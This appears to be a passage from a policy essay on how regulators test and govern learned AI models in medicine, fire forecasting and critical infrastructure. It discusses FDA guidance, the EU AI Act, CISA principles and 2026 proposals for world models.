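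In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It asks developers to describe the model and its data, keep test data separate from training data, report performance with confidence intervals and for different groups of patients, and plan for monitoring after release. Developers should also tell users what the device does, what inputs it needs and where it performs poorly. None of this requires them to explain what the model's internal numbers mean. Under another FDA guideline, a manufacturer can get specified updates approved in advance if it also specifies how it will test them, which suits a model that needs regular retraining.

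Explanation has its strongest legal effect where it helps software avoid FDA review. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses a medical image or a continuous signal, such as a heart trace, cannot use this exemption, so a clear explanation cannot replace clinical evidence for a model that reads a patient's monitors.

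An independent test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found that it performed worse than its developer had reported. The model predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis. Its score for ranking patients by risk was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. These findings required patient outcome data that the developer did not control, but not an understanding of how the model worked.

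### Fire forecasts and evacuation

Fire alarms are approved based on how they behave in tests. Under UL 268, the American standard for smoke detectors, laboratories expose each design to burning and smouldering materials, and to smoke from cooking hamburgers, which should not set it off too early. A system that forecasts fires is harder to approve, because a laboratory cannot reproduce every building or hillside.

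For nuclear plants, the US regulator and the Electric Power Research Institute have compared several conventional fire models with experiments (*Verification and Validation of Selected Fire Models*, 2007, extended in 2016). Engineers can use each model's typical bias and scatter to correct a prediction. For example, a model might predict that a cable will warm by 300 degrees, when its predictions in past experiments were 5% too low on average and the remaining errors had a standard deviation of 10%. The best estimate is then a rise of 316 degrees, with a standard deviation of 32. If the cable fails after warming by 330 degrees, the chance of failure is about one in three, although the raw prediction was below that limit. Engineers could apply the same method to a learned model, provided the experiments resemble its intended use.

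Wildfire forecasting has no comparable approval process in the United States. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical wildfire commander in their brief but do not propose specific pass marks for a forecasting system. For evacuation, the useful measurement is how much earlier than forecast a fire can arrive. Suppose a town takes 3 hours to evacuate and the model predicts that the fire will arrive in 5. If 1 in 10 past fires arrived in 60% of the predicted time or less, there is a 10% chance that the fire will arrive before the last residents leave, even if the order goes out immediately. A commander can act on that figure without knowing how the model works, though a map showing the wind forecast and roads the model assumed would help reveal a mistake.

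### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across sectors and places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a *safety component* in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The text adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example.

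Under the EU AI Act, a model that predicts overloads and disconnects power lines would probably be high-risk, while one that forecasts demand only for setting prices would not. Advisory systems are harder to classify because they only recommend actions to grid operators, but a wrong forecast could endanger people if operators rely on it. The Act also covers AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, so a wildfire model that ranks where to send fire crews could be high-risk even if one that only maps the fire is not.

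Four articles matter most for a learned model:

- **Record-keeping (Article 12).** The system must log events automatically throughout its life.
- **Transparency (Article 13).** Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the accuracy, and the circumstances that could create risks.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it.
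- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** The system must be accurate enough for its purpose and cope with errors and faults, for which the article mentions backups and fail-safe plans.

The Act sets no failure rate, so a developer would still need a standard such as IEC 61508 to decide what "accurate enough" means. The article on human oversight is also hard to apply to some infrastructure. When grid frequency can reach its limit in four seconds, engineers have to exercise human control by setting limits beforehand.

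Whether the Act requires interpretable models is disputed. Wala argues that inherently explainable models are the best way to comply in critical infrastructure, but also reports Panigutti and colleagues' conclusion that the Act relies on documentation and oversight and does not mandate such models or any explanation technique. The final text supports Panigutti and colleagues. Article 13 requires information that explains an output only "where applicable", and the separate right of affected people to an explanation of a decision does not cover critical infrastructure. A model that outputs line loads in megawatts could meet Article 13 even if its latent state is unreadable, while one that outputs only an abstract score would have more difficulty.

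The Act is weaker on independent evaluation, because a supplier of AI for critical infrastructure may assess its own compliance without an outside body. After release, the supplier must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards supporting them were late. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for AI in critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover start on 2 August 2028.

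### CISA's guidance on industrial control

The United States has no equivalent law. In December 2025, its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in several countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment.

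The agencies advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, check whether a simpler tool would do the job, assign responsibility for testing and oversight, and ensure that people can intervene. They recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI rather than giving the AI permanent access to the network. If a learned model runs outside the control network and receives copies of the readings, an intruder who takes over the model can mislead operators but cannot directly open a valve.

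The agencies' firmest guidance is that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. They treat poor explainability as a risk because operators may be unable to diagnose a wrong output, and they ask vendors to disclose how their products use AI. An operator could follow all of this guidance while using a black-box model, as long as the plant could return to manual or conventional control.

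### Proposals specific to world models

The rules so far apply to AI or software in general. In 2026, several American groups proposed measures specifically for world models, beginning with the Stanford brief. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing policy governs what an AI system generates or may do, and that world models also raise the question of whether the learned environment is valid. They want safeguards to become stricter as a system gets closer to safety-critical simulation or physical action.

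The first proposed safeguard is *measurement science*, meaning public research into how to test these models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop shared methods, and agencies for each sector would define the conditions and reporting rules. Another is independent evaluation, in which outsiders both choose the test conditions and run the tests. The choice of conditions matters because an outside laboratory that tests a vehicle only on dry roads will not discover that the vehicle's model underestimates skidding.

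They also want each system to keep time-stamped logs of its sensor readings, its inferred state and its actions, which investigators could use to reconstruct an accident and assign responsibility. This goes further than the AI Act's general duty to log events. Recording the inferred state takes little storage. A latent state of 192 numbers, saved ten times a second at four bytes each, needs about 0.7 gigabytes a day, far less than the camera footage. Using the record is harder, because investigators would also need the exact model to replay the numbers.

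In an interview about Stanford HAI's brief *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), co-author Amy Zegart proposes starting without a new law, by requiring independent testing, access to the simulated environment and real-world validation for every government purchase. This would cover only what governments buy, but many water systems, hospitals and transit networks are public.

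The brief discloses that its publisher, Stanford HAI, has received money from Nvidia and Google, which both develop world models, and that Li is chief executive of World Labs while on partial leave from Stanford. Zhang and colleagues state that no outside entity sets the institute's research agenda. Some of their proposals, such as publicly funded data and computing power, would benefit developers, but outside testing and access to vendors' simulators would burden them.

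Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the brief into questions for contracts and audits. It would require validation whenever a model's output moves equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certificate, whether the model is a renderer, a simulator or a planner. A video generator made for film-makers would need validation once someone used it to test a vehicle. The post also adds the model and simulator versions, any decision by a safety layer and any human intervention to the incident record. Investigators would need these details to tell a bad forecast from a failed override. The post's closing questions include who can stop a deployment when the evidence proves inadequate.

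Tran, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, asks which authority would certify such a system. American regulators for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants each cover part of the field. The Defense Department's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires tests under attack, but does not require testers to check whether the simulated world in which a system trained was trustworthy. Tran also asks how regulators should treat failures that become visible only after deployment, and suggests that regulators may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability, or on runtime monitors that can intervene. Recalls could work for a medical device whose errors are frequent and individually limited, but they are a poor substitute for evidence gathered before deployment on a power grid, where the first detected failure may be a blackout.

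### The case against early rules

Zhang and colleagues call a rigid set of rules for world models "premature and ill-conceived". The types of model are merging, so a threshold for simulators could soon be obsolete, or a developer could avoid it by calling the product a planner. Stanford Law School adds that the science of evaluating these models is incomplete. A regulator that fixed a pass mark now might choose one of the video benchmarks that are poor measures of physical accuracy, and suppliers would then optimise their models for it. The delay to the AI Act gives this argument some support, because legislators had set dates before the supporting standards existed.

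Waiting also has risks. Zegart warns in the Stanford HAI interview that changing course will be much harder once proprietary systems are embedded in critical infrastructure. A utility that has replaced its conventional simulator with a learned model and lost the engineers who ran the simulator cannot easily comply with a later rule to check the model against it.

The objection applies much more to technical thresholds than to duties that do not depend on a model's design. Recording incidents, using an outside tester and limiting failures per demand make sense for any architecture. IEC 61508 set limits on failures per demand for programmable electronics long before anyone proposed using a world model in a control room. A regulator could adopt such duties now and choose benchmarks once researchers have better ones.
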